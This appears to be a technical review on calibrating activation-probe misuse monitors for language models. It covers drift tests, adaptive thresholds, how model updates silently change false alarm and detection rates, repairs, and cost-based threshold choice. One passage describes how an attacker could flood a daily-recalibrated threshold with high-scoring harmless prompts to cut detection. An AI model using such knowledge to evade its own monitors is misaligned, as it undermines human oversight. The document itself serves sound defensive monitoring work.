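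The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, but 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in the experiments. The researchers monitored restaurant reviews, photographs of birds and clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco. In the restaurant experiment, the share of reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest detector used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about what had changed, and soon found one about ambiance. On the clinical notes, where the change was broader, classifiers that used numerical representations of the text were faster. The learning detectors beat fixed ones on the clinical notes, and the best of them did so in all three settings.

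Zhou and colleagues did not test activation monitors. A developer could probably use activations as the numerical representation, but the method would detect changes in the traffic, which might not change the monitor's error rates.

### Drift that changes the error rates

The drift in the clinical notes did no obvious harm. It came from a known model update, after which doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material. An alarm was useful because staff wanted to know what had changed, but it would have been a poor reason to withdraw the system.

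For an activation monitor, most drift is of this harmless kind. If many new users ask for recipes in French, their activations will differ from those in the calibration set, but the monitor may still score them all near zero. A test sensitive to any change would raise an alarm anyway. Model updates cause the same problem. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a general drift test also raised alarms on about half of the harmless updates.

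Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing for a rise in the error rate instead. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, calculates an upper confidence limit U on the error rate before deployment, and updates a lower confidence limit L on the rate since then. The test raises an alarm when

L > U + ε.

The limit L has to hold at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check it after every observation. In one experiment, a classifier trained on clean images of handwritten digits received distorted ones. Only shifting the digits consistently caused a large rise in errors, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests for an excessive rise in risk rather than for change in general.

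These tests need labels, but a developer can track false alarms with very few. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the share of conversations the monitor flags is close to its false alarm rate. If that share rises, reviewers can read a sample of the alarms to see whether the cause is new harmless traffic or a wave of attacks.

A fall in detection is much harder to notice. If 50 people start using a new jailbreak, no test on a million conversations a day is likely to detect the change. The developer can at least rerun known attacks in forms that are becoming common, as Kramár and colleagues did by hiding attacks in long prompts. These tests would reveal a problem like dilution, but not an attack that nobody has seen.

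### Baselines that absorb a fault

Once a test detects drift, the developer has to decide what to do about the threshold. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that old guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt on data from the new conditions. For a threshold, this means recalibrating on recent harmless conversations.

Process engineers often automate this step, because machines wear and raw materials vary even when nothing is wrong. In moving-window principal component analysis, they refit the model and its limits on the latest readings and drop the oldest. In the recursive version, they update the averages and covariances with each reading. For a single average m, the update is

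m ← (1 − β)m + βx,

where a larger β makes the baseline follow new readings faster.

Such a baseline can adapt to a slow fault and hide it. Suppose an engineer takes one reading a day, with an alarm limit three standard deviations above the baseline, and a fault raises the readings by 0.05 standard deviations a day. Ignoring random variation, a fixed baseline would trigger an alarm after about 60 days. With β = 0.05, the baseline soon rises as fast as the readings, which never get more than one standard deviation above it. After 200 days the readings are ten standard deviations too high, without an alarm.

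Attackers could exploit the same weakness in an activation monitor. Suppose the service with a million conversations a day resets its threshold daily so that 1% of the latest traffic, or about 10,000 conversations, exceeds it. If an attacker sends 5,000 harmless prompts a day that score very high, those prompts take up about half of the alarms, and the threshold rises until only 0.5% of ordinary conversations exceed it. If scores follow the bell curves used earlier to compare calibration sets, detection falls from 37% to 28%.

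The usual safeguard is to keep the original baseline as well and raise an alarm when the adapted one moves too far from it. In the gauge example, limiting that movement to three standard deviations would reveal the fault after about 80 days. Engineers can also cap the speed of updates, delay them long enough for someone to discover a fault, or require a person to approve each new baseline.

Another common safeguard is to reset the threshold without the readings that raised an alarm, but this doesn't help with a slow fault that never raises one. If the threshold is set at a percentile, leaving out those readings also lowers it, just as deleting the top calibration scores does, and each reset lowers it further. After ten resets, a 1% false alarm rate would have risen to about 10%.

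### Updating the threshold from labels

The developer can also adjust the threshold θ after each harmless conversation, using the rule

θ ← θ + η(error − α).

α is the target false alarm rate, η is the step size, and the error is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it did not. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.01, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099, and each harmless conversation that raises no alarm lowers it by 0.0001. The increases and decreases cancel out when one harmless conversation in 100 raises an alarm.

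Adding up all the steps gives

average error − α = (final θ − initial θ) / (η × number of conversations).

If scores range from 0 to 1, the threshold cannot end up much more than 1 from where it started. After 100,000 harmless conversations, the average false alarm rate is therefore within about 0.1 percentage points of the target, however the traffic has changed. The rate may still have been far too high in one week and too low in another. The rule also does not protect the detection rate, and many high-scoring harmless prompts would still raise the threshold.

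The rule requires a label for every conversation, but reviewers usually label only those that the monitor flagged. If the developer updates on those labels alone, every false alarm raises the threshold and nothing lowers it. When the threshold is meant to limit false alarms, the developer can fix this by treating all unflagged conversations as harmless. On the example service, this would be wrong for only 40 of about 990,000. The developer cannot do the same when the threshold is meant to limit missed attacks, because the assumption would be that there are none.

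Labelling some conversations at random solves this in principle. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) applies the idea to checking a language model's answers. Cheap verifiers score each answer, and the system accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends the rest to an expensive but reliable judge. It also sends the judge a small random share of the answers it has accepted or rejected. Without these checks, the system might never correct a threshold that accepted too many wrong answers.

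Each update then takes the form

θ ← θ + η(error − α)/q,

where q is the probability that the judge would check that answer. If the judge checks one accepted answer in 50, each of those labels counts 50 times. On average, the threshold moves as it would if the judge had checked everything.

The researchers tested the method on mathematics, logic puzzles and trivia, in streams that alternated between easy and hard questions. With a 20% target for both kinds of error, the system wrongly accepted 14–20% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 11–20% of correct ones, while the judge checked 15–25% of all answers. Two comparison systems, each with a single verifier, wrongly accepted 26–84% of incorrect answers. These systems also had adaptive thresholds, so the experiment does not show how much the random checks contributed.

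Attacks are much rarer than wrong answers, so random labels are far less informative for a misuse monitor. Suppose the developer of the example service checks at least 1% of all conversations at random, or 10,000 a day. Hajihashemi and Shen prove a bound that includes a term that shrinks as labels accumulate. After 100 days, this term is about 0.3 percentage points for the false alarm rate but still about 30 points for the miss rate, because only 10,000 attacks have occurred in that time. The developer would probably find more attacks for the same amount of reviewing by checking high-scoring conversations more often than low-scoring ones, and dividing by q would remain valid.

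## When the monitored model is updated

A new version of the model changes a monitor's scores even if the traffic stays the same. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and further training of the model changes those activations. Developers often fine-tune their models on new data, release new versions and quantize them, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. If the old probe and threshold stay in place, the false alarm rate is unknown until someone measures it again.

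Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about how much updating a model harms the probes that monitor it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often makes a probe much worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Shire and Kim, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that separated the two almost as well after an update as before, but one probe raised 15 times as many false alarms.

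### Why an update moves the scores

Suppose an update changes a prompt's activation from z to z + d. A linear probe's score, w·z + b, then changes by w·d, so only the part of d along the probe's direction w affects the score. The average of w·d over harmless prompts shifts their scores up or down, and its variation between prompts usually makes the scores more spread out.

A model's activations can change a lot without making a probe worse at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have only learned to predict text. Each probe was then applied unchanged to two models built from its base model: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe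 one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one for whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

The false alarm rate is much more sensitive. In the bell curve example used earlier to compare calibration sets, harmful scores are centred two standard deviations above harmless ones, and the threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate.

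| Effect of the update | False alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 |
| All scores rise by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 57% | 0.921 |
| The same rise, and harmless scores spread out by a fifth | 6.4% | 57% | 0.900 |
| All scores fall by half a standard deviation | 0.2% | 20% | 0.921 |

The threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. After the rise it is 1.83 above, and 3.4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. If the spread also grows by a fifth, the distance shrinks to 1.83/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations, and 6.4% lies beyond. False alarms on the example service would then increase from 10,000 to 64,000 a day.

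AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every prompt's score by the same amount does not change it. Varshney (2026) demonstrated this with simulated scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. The shift reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, not far above guessing, while AUROC stayed the same.

Tsatsos's probes show a similar effect on real models. At their default threshold, they flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

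### Changes in AUROC after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran them unchanged on updated versions of the same models. The updates included several kinds of quantization and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each of the 2,520 cells in the results is one combination of model, update, monitoring task, layer and probe. Duan counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large.

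| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models, but the percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells, because the cells come from only 21 updated models. Merging the added weights made almost no difference, so there were effectively only eight separate fine-tuning runs.

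The monitoring tasks also differed greatly. The table below combines all the updates. Its last column shows how much detection changed when the threshold was reset to give a 1% false alarm rate on the updated model.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Large drops | Median change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | −10.0 points |
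| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | −11.7 points |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | 8% | −3.3 points |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, possibly because they detect a narrow detail of the text. Another reason is that some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information. The high-stakes probes had fewer large drops in AUROC than the probes for harmful requests, but their detection rate fell slightly more. These detection figures are rough because a test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false alarm rate allows only one or two false alarms.

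Monitors that read the model's answers may be more fragile than those that read prompts. In a smaller test of 12 cells, Duan's probes on answers lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

In most cases, fine-tuning moved the signal instead of erasing it. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### False alarm rates at a fixed threshold

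Shire and Kim measured the effect of keeping both the probe and the threshold after a model update, using 16 updates between publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained probes on the older model to detect harmful prompts, chose the best layer, and set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. They tested two of the updates on two datasets and the other 14 on one, for a total of 18 results.

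The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows six of the results.

| Update | False alarm rate, relative to before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | × 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
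| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | × 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day on the example service. (The ratio in the table differs slightly from 15.12/1.01 because it is an average over 1,000 random splits of the data.) Detection also rose, as it did in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, because the update had raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts.

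The change in the last row is more dangerous. Detection halved, but the false alarm rate also fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, so users would have had fewer blocked requests to complain about. AUROC fell by only 0.004. A developer who counted alarms would have noticed the sudden drop in their number, but only after releasing the new model.

These results don't show how often updates cause such changes. False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine results in the first half of the study, and in two of nine in the second half. Most updates in the first half turned base models into chat models, while most in the second half were to models that already followed instructions. The two halves also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in false alarms. When Shire and Kim read the activation at the last position instead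 of averaging over the prompt, some results in the second half changed category.

A small non-linear probe was also tested on the first nine results. Its false alarm rate at least doubled in seven of them, so the problem is not limited to linear probes.

A further experiment by Shire and Kim suggests that safety training can be especially disruptive. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, the false alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with general instructions and 21 times the target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. At the probe's usual layer, the average activation moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction, but it moved so far that even the small part along that direction mattered. They think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful.

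### The two-moment model

Much of the change in the false alarm rate comes from the average and spread of the harmless scores, as in the bell-curve example. Shire and Kim tested this with a two-moment model, so called because the mean and the standard deviation derive from a distribution's first two moments. If harmless scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model replaces each old score x with

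x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀.

The predicted false alarm rate is the share of these adjusted scores above the old threshold. The formula keeps the shape of the original distribution, so the scores do not have to be normally distributed.

In the second half of the study, the two-moment model predicted the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 for 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. Predictions that used only the change in the mean were this close for 73.0%. Many of these cases are easy because the rate hardly moved. Among the 22 where it did move, the two-moment model was accurate in 77% and the mean alone in 41%, so including the change in spread improves the prediction.

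The statistical model can explain a change but not forecast it, because finding μ₁ and σ₁ requires running harmless prompts through the updated model.

### How the two studies fit together

Duan measured whether harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, and Shire and Kim measured whether the old threshold still gives the intended error rates. A probe can fail either test while passing the other. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their own 18 results and found no failures, although the false alarm rate had changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of them.

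Duan did not report false alarm rates at the old threshold, so the finding that quantization does little harm applies only to how well a probe separates prompts. Varshney points out that some quantization methods add offsets to the activations, which could shift every score. A developer should measure the false alarm rate after quantization too.

The studies disagree about how much AUROC falls. The median loss was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs and 0.037 in Duan's. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference, but probe quality is a likely reason. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 examples and included six fixed layers whether or not they suited the task. Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples, the best layer and a strong penalty on large weights. Their AUROC losses reached 0.106 at other layers and 0.157 with a weaker penalty. A well-trained probe at a well-chosen layer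 probably loses less of its ability to separate prompts, but it still needs a new threshold.

### Checks after an update

The most useful check is to run a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many score above the old threshold. Shire and Kim compared this with three other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. They called a combination damaged if its false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved on separate test prompts.

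| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for any shift in scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| False alarm rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| False alarms counted directly | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC check missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the most damage, but it often flagged harmless changes, as did other general drift tests.

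The estimated rate treats the scores as a bell curve. With threshold T, the estimate after the update is

1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The check divides this by the same estimate for the old scores and flags the update if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the bell-curve example with the wider spread, the result is 6.4.

Counting and estimating did about equally well here because each stored set had only 1,000 harmless prompts, too few for a precise count at a 1% rate. With 10,000 stored prompts, counting is probably better because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

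The stored set should also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the developer should count false alarms on those separately. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false alarm rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged these prompts 2.2 times as often. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, a middle-layer probe flagged 48% of these prompts, up from 5%.

The developer needs canary prompts to check whether the monitor still detects harm, because none of these counts measures that. Canary prompts are labelled harmful prompts that are kept secret and used only for testing. Fifty would have been enough to expose the failure in the Mistral chat model, where the number detected would have dropped from about 37 to 18.

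Canary prompts are most useful when they cover each category of harm separately. Shire and Kim simulated a malicious update that weakened detection of one category and left the overall error rates almost unchanged. In some runs, neither the AUROC check nor the estimated false alarm rate revealed the change, but canary prompts, with 47 to 99 per category, revealed it in all of those runs. However, Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and it would not protect a category without canary prompts.

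Similarity between the old and new activations is a poor substitute for these checks. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 at every layer, where 1 means identical, and the false alarm rate still tripled. A cosine similarity between two estimated directions is also hard to interpret, because sampling noise alone keeps it below 1. Varshney gives the expected value for two independent estimates of the same direction as about

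1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of prompts per class, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation in one dimension. For a small Qwen model with n = 256, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61, the result is 0.994. A similarity of 0.99 could therefore be close to what two samples from an unchanged model would give.

### What each repair restores

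Once the checks have found a problem, the right repair depends on whether the scores have all shifted by about the same amount or the signal has weakened. In Varshney's simulations, choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large common shift, but only 17–37% of that lost to a weaker signal. To distinguish the two, Varshney recommends running the same prompts through the old and updated models and fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old. A slope near 1 with a nonzero intercept indicates a common shift, while a flatter line with more scatter suggests a weaker signal.

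| Repair | What it needs | Main result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Stored harmless prompts | False alarm rate returned to 0.98–1.02 times the target |
| Restandardize the activations | The probe's original training prompts | False alarm rate returned to 1.01–1.71 times the target |
| Realign the activations | The same unlabelled prompts run through both models | AUROC recovered in all 111 cases that needed it, but the false alarm rate often stayed off target |
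| Retrain the probe | Labelled prompts | A median of 98% of the lost AUROC recovered |
| Use anchored representations | A different kind of probe, trained before the update | AUROC fell by 0.1–4.2 points after fine-tuning, compared with 4.8–9.8 for ordinary probes |

**Resetting the threshold.** The developer runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and recalibrates the threshold on the new scores, using the same sample sizes as before. This restores the false alarm rate but not necessarily the detection rate. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, Shire and Kim's probe detected 79% of harmful prompts at the old threshold. With the false alarm rate back at 1%, it detected 35%, compared with 40% before the update. As in any calibration, the stored prompts have to resemble the service's traffic.

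A service with several thresholds can recalibrate them together. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 corresponds to a 1% false alarm rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. The developer refits this conversion on harmless examples at every release, so the systems that use the scores can keep their thresholds. In a test on credit card fraud, the false alarm rates were within 2.3% of their targets down to the 0.1% level. For example, a 1% target gave 1.02%. The test used a single detector, not a series of releases. The method does not change how well a detector separates fraud from ordinary payments.

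**Restandardization.** Many probes standardize each activation dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Restandardization recalculates both on the updated model and keeps the probe's weights and threshold. It works reasonably well if the developer uses the same balance of harmful and harmless prompts as in training. Using live traffic that was 1% harmful raised the false alarm rate to between 5 and 24 times the target, which in most cases was worse than making no repair.

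The bell-curve example shows why. In balanced training data, the average lies halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, one standard deviation above the harmless one. In live traffic, the average is almost the same as the harmless one. Subtracting this lower average raises every score by about one standard deviation, which increases the false alarm rate from 1% to about 9%.

**Realignment.** The developer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that converts each new activation z into an approximation of the old one, then applies the old probe to Az. Duan considered a probe repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. By this lenient standard, realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it, and those for personal information regained almost all of their original AUROC.

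However, the old threshold does not reliably give the target false alarm rate after realignment. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of matrix on 27 updates and fine-tuning runs. The false alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with an unrestricted matrix, and in 13 with a matrix that could only rotate or reflect the activations. Realignment is still useful when AUROC has fallen and labelled examples are unavailable, but the developer has to calibrate a new threshold afterwards.

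**Retraining.** If the developer has kept the labelled training prompts, retraining the probe is usually the better way to fix a weakened signal. It takes little computation, and labels that describe the prompts remain valid after the update. If the labels describe the model's own answers, the developer needs to collect new answers and label them. Tsatsos found that probes trained on a successor model always did better than the original probe had done on its base model, by 0.003 to 0.052 AUROC.

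**Anchored representations.** An anchored probe does not read activations directly. It reads the angles between a prompt's activation and those of a few hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, join a prompt's activations from several layers into one long vector g(x) and compute its angle to each anchor aᵢ:

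rᵢ = arccos[ g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ].

The probe then takes a weighted sum of these angles.

After fine-tuning, anchored probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.1–1.2 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while ordinary probes lost 4.8–8.1. On Qwen2.5-3B, anchored probes lost 3.3–4.2 points and ordinary probes lost 8.0–9.8. The anchored probes combined six layers while each ordinary probe read one, which may explain part of the advantage. On the 7B model, single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary probes in most tests.

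Recomputing the anchors' activations on the updated model was not reliably better than keeping the old ones, and in some tests on the 3B model it nearly doubled the loss. One might have expected recomputing to keep the angles more stable, since the prompts and anchors would then move together.

Unlike ordinary probes, anchored probes can also be used on an entirely different model, even though models with the same number of dimensions use those dimensions differently. In a test on unsafe answers, moving the probe to another model lowered AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864. But probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct did no better than guessing when moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model worked well.

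The results for updates are in AUROC, so they do not show whether an old threshold would still work. Comparing an activation with 300 anchors also takes about 300 times as much arithmetic as running a linear probe on the same layers. For a developer who can retrain, an ordinary probe is usually the simpler choice.

### A procedure for each update

The procedure relies on data the developer stored beforehand: a random sample of harmless traffic, a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the labelled training prompts, and canary prompts for each category of harm. The developer must protect all of this data from tampering.

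1. **Decide what counts as an update.** New weights, a different numerical precision, and changes to the model's configuration, system prompt or chat format can all change the scores. Different hardware probably matters much less. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor, the false alarm rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value.
2. **Run the stored prompts through both models before release.** At the old threshold, record the false alarm rate on each harmless set and the detection rate for each category of harm. A developer with too many probes to test at once can start with those for narrow details such as personal information. Duan also built a model that predicts which probes an update will damage, and it found failures much faster than checking in random order.
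3. **Re-set the threshold, then measure detection again.** Comparing detection at the old threshold is misleading because the false alarm rate may have changed too. If detection at the new threshold is close to its previous level, the old probe can stay.
4. **Retrain the probe if detection has fallen too far.** Realignment is the alternative if there are no labelled prompts. In either case, calibrate the threshold again on harmless prompts that played no part in the repair.
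5. **Reset everything else that uses the scores.** Moving averages, cumulative sums and drift tests all depend on the old model's normal scores. Without new baselines, a drift test may raise an alarm about the update itself.
6. **Pin the version of any SAE.** Record which SAE, layer and feature numbers the monitor uses, and which version of the model they were tested on. Feature numbers have no meaning in another dictionary, so an automatic SAE update could connect an alarm to an unrelated concept.
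7. **Count alarms after release.** Compare the share of traffic flagged in the first days with the rate expected from the stored prompts. A large difference in either direction is a reason to read a sample of the conversations.

An old SAE may still work on an updated model, but the developer has to test it. Tsatsos cites experiments by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained for it. An SAE for an early Gemma model transferred poorly. Tsatsos also cites a study by Galichin and colleagues in which features remained relevant after fine-tuning but were active in different patterns. Varshney cites a case in which quantization degraded 18.7% of the active features even though it slightly improved the model's text predictions.

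For a monitor built on features, the developer should therefore recheck on the updated model that each feature is active on real examples of the harm. If a feature is no longer active on them, a new threshold cannot fix the problem, but the developer can switch to a linear probe until a new SAE is ready.

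## Weighing missed detections against false alarms

Recalibration gives a developer the false alarm rate they choose, but they still have to decide whether that should be 0.1%, 1% or 5%. A lower rate means more missed attacks. The developer can set a limit on the false alarm rate and detect as many attacks as possible within it, or assign a weight to each kind of mistake and choose the threshold that minimises the weighted total. A limit is usually more practical, because the right weights are hard to know and the resulting threshold is very sensitive to them.

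### A budget for false alarms

The bell curve example from earlier sections applies to both methods. Scores for harmful conversations are centred two standard deviations above scores for harmless ones, and the service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful.

As in Neyman-Pearson classification, the developer uses the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within the budget.

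| Budget | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 50,000 |

The budget can also determine which monitor is best. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett compare three classifiers under three limits, and a different classifier detects the most under each limit. A developer who changes the budget should therefore compare the candidate monitors again.

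### The lowest expected cost

Suppose a conversation has probability p of being harmful. Raising an alarm costs c_false if the conversation is harmless, or (1 − p)c_false on average. Letting it pass costs c_miss if it is harmful, or p·c_miss on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act even when the probability of a real problem is only 0.1%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

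To apply the rule, the developer has to convert the score to a probability. In the bell curve example, a score s is e^(2s − 2) times as likely in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, the best threshold is

s = 1 + ½ log[(1 − π)c_false / (π·c_miss)].

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a missed detection counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 2.15. The monitor then flags 1.6% of harmless conversations and detects 44% of harmful ones.

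A probe's own output needs a correction for the base rate. If a share b of its training examples were harmful, Elkan's correction multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by

[π/(1 − π)] / [b/(1 − b)].

For an accurate probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a true probability of 0.1% corresponds to an output of about 0.91.

The rule also shows when a lower threshold is worth the extra false alarms. Provost and Fawcett plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate and calculate the slope at which the two costs balance, (1 − π)c_false / (π·c_miss). Here the slope is about 10, so each extra percentage point of false alarms has to add at least 10 points of detection. Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.6% meets this requirement, since it adds about 12 points of detection per point of false alarms, but raising it from 1.6% to 5% adds only about 6.

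### Uncertain costs and base rates

The base rate and the costs enter the formula only as a combined ratio, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out for cost-sensitive classification in general. Overestimating the number of attacks tenfold therefore has the same effect as overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold.

| Harmful share | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
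|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 84% |

A wrong guess about how bad a miss is can lead to a poor threshold. Suppose the second row is correct. Without a monitor, the 100 attacks do as much harm each day as 100,000 false alarms. The best threshold reduces the total to about 72,000. A developer who thinks a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms will end up with a total of about 91,000. One who thinks it is as bad as 10,000 will end up with about 175,000, which is worse than having no monitor.

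The 1% budget would give a loss of about 73,000, close to the minimum. This is because a 1% budget is the best choice when one miss is as bad as about 700 false alarms, which happens to be near the assumed ratio. A developer can calculate the ratio that any budget implies and judge whether it is plausible.

Costs and base rates are rarely known precisely. In Provost and Fawcett's example of fraud, the amount of fraud changes monthly and the costs depend on staffing. The cost of helping someone build a weapon is even harder to estimate. Gao describes both methods but uses budgets, without having measured the costs of reviews and blocked actions. But a budget stays the same even if attacks become ten times as common, so the developer should revisit it when there is good evidence of such a change.

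Working with real probes, Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the probes missed far too many. They settled on a weight of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for ordinary false alarms. For the type of probe they selected, raising the weight on misses from 1 to 5 increased false alarms on short, ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and cut missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. For attacks rewritten as stories, the miss rate fell from 70% to 42%. They also tried hard limits on the false alarm rate but found them confusing, because the results jumped when a monitor crossed a limit.

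Costs matter much less when a score separates the two classes almost perfectly. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used SAE features to detect when GPT-2 small would confuse two people's names. With assumed costs of $50 for a miss and $0.42 for a false alarm, the best threshold detected 99% of errors with no measured false alarms. The same monitor and threshold remained best for error rates from 0.5% to 10%. Misuse scores overlap far more, so this result is a poor guide to how sensitive a misuse monitor would be.

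A developer who assigns costs has to measure them all from the same baseline. Elkan found a contradiction in the cost table of a public dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting someone who would have repaid and 0 to rejecting someone who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

Counting the cost of human review only for false alarms is a similar mistake if a reviewer spends as long on true alarms. Every alarm then incurs the same review cost, r. If reviews and misses are the only costs, the break-even probability is r/c_miss, not r/(r + c_miss). The two are almost equal when a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews, but they are 50% and 33% when it costs as much as two.

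### Different thresholds for logging, checking and blocking

The harm done by a false alarm, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends on whether the developer logs the conversation, sends it for a second check or blocks the answer. Each response therefore needs its own threshold on the same score.

Suppose a wrongly blocked answer costs 1 and an attack that nobody stops costs 1,000. A log entry costs 0.001 and gives investigators a 10% chance of stopping the attacker in time. A second check costs 0.1, blocks 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Comparing each response with the next milder one gives these thresholds:

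| Response | Score above | Harmless conversations affected | Harmful conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.15 | 56% | 98% |
| Log and check | 1.15 | 12% | 80% |
| Block without a check | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% |

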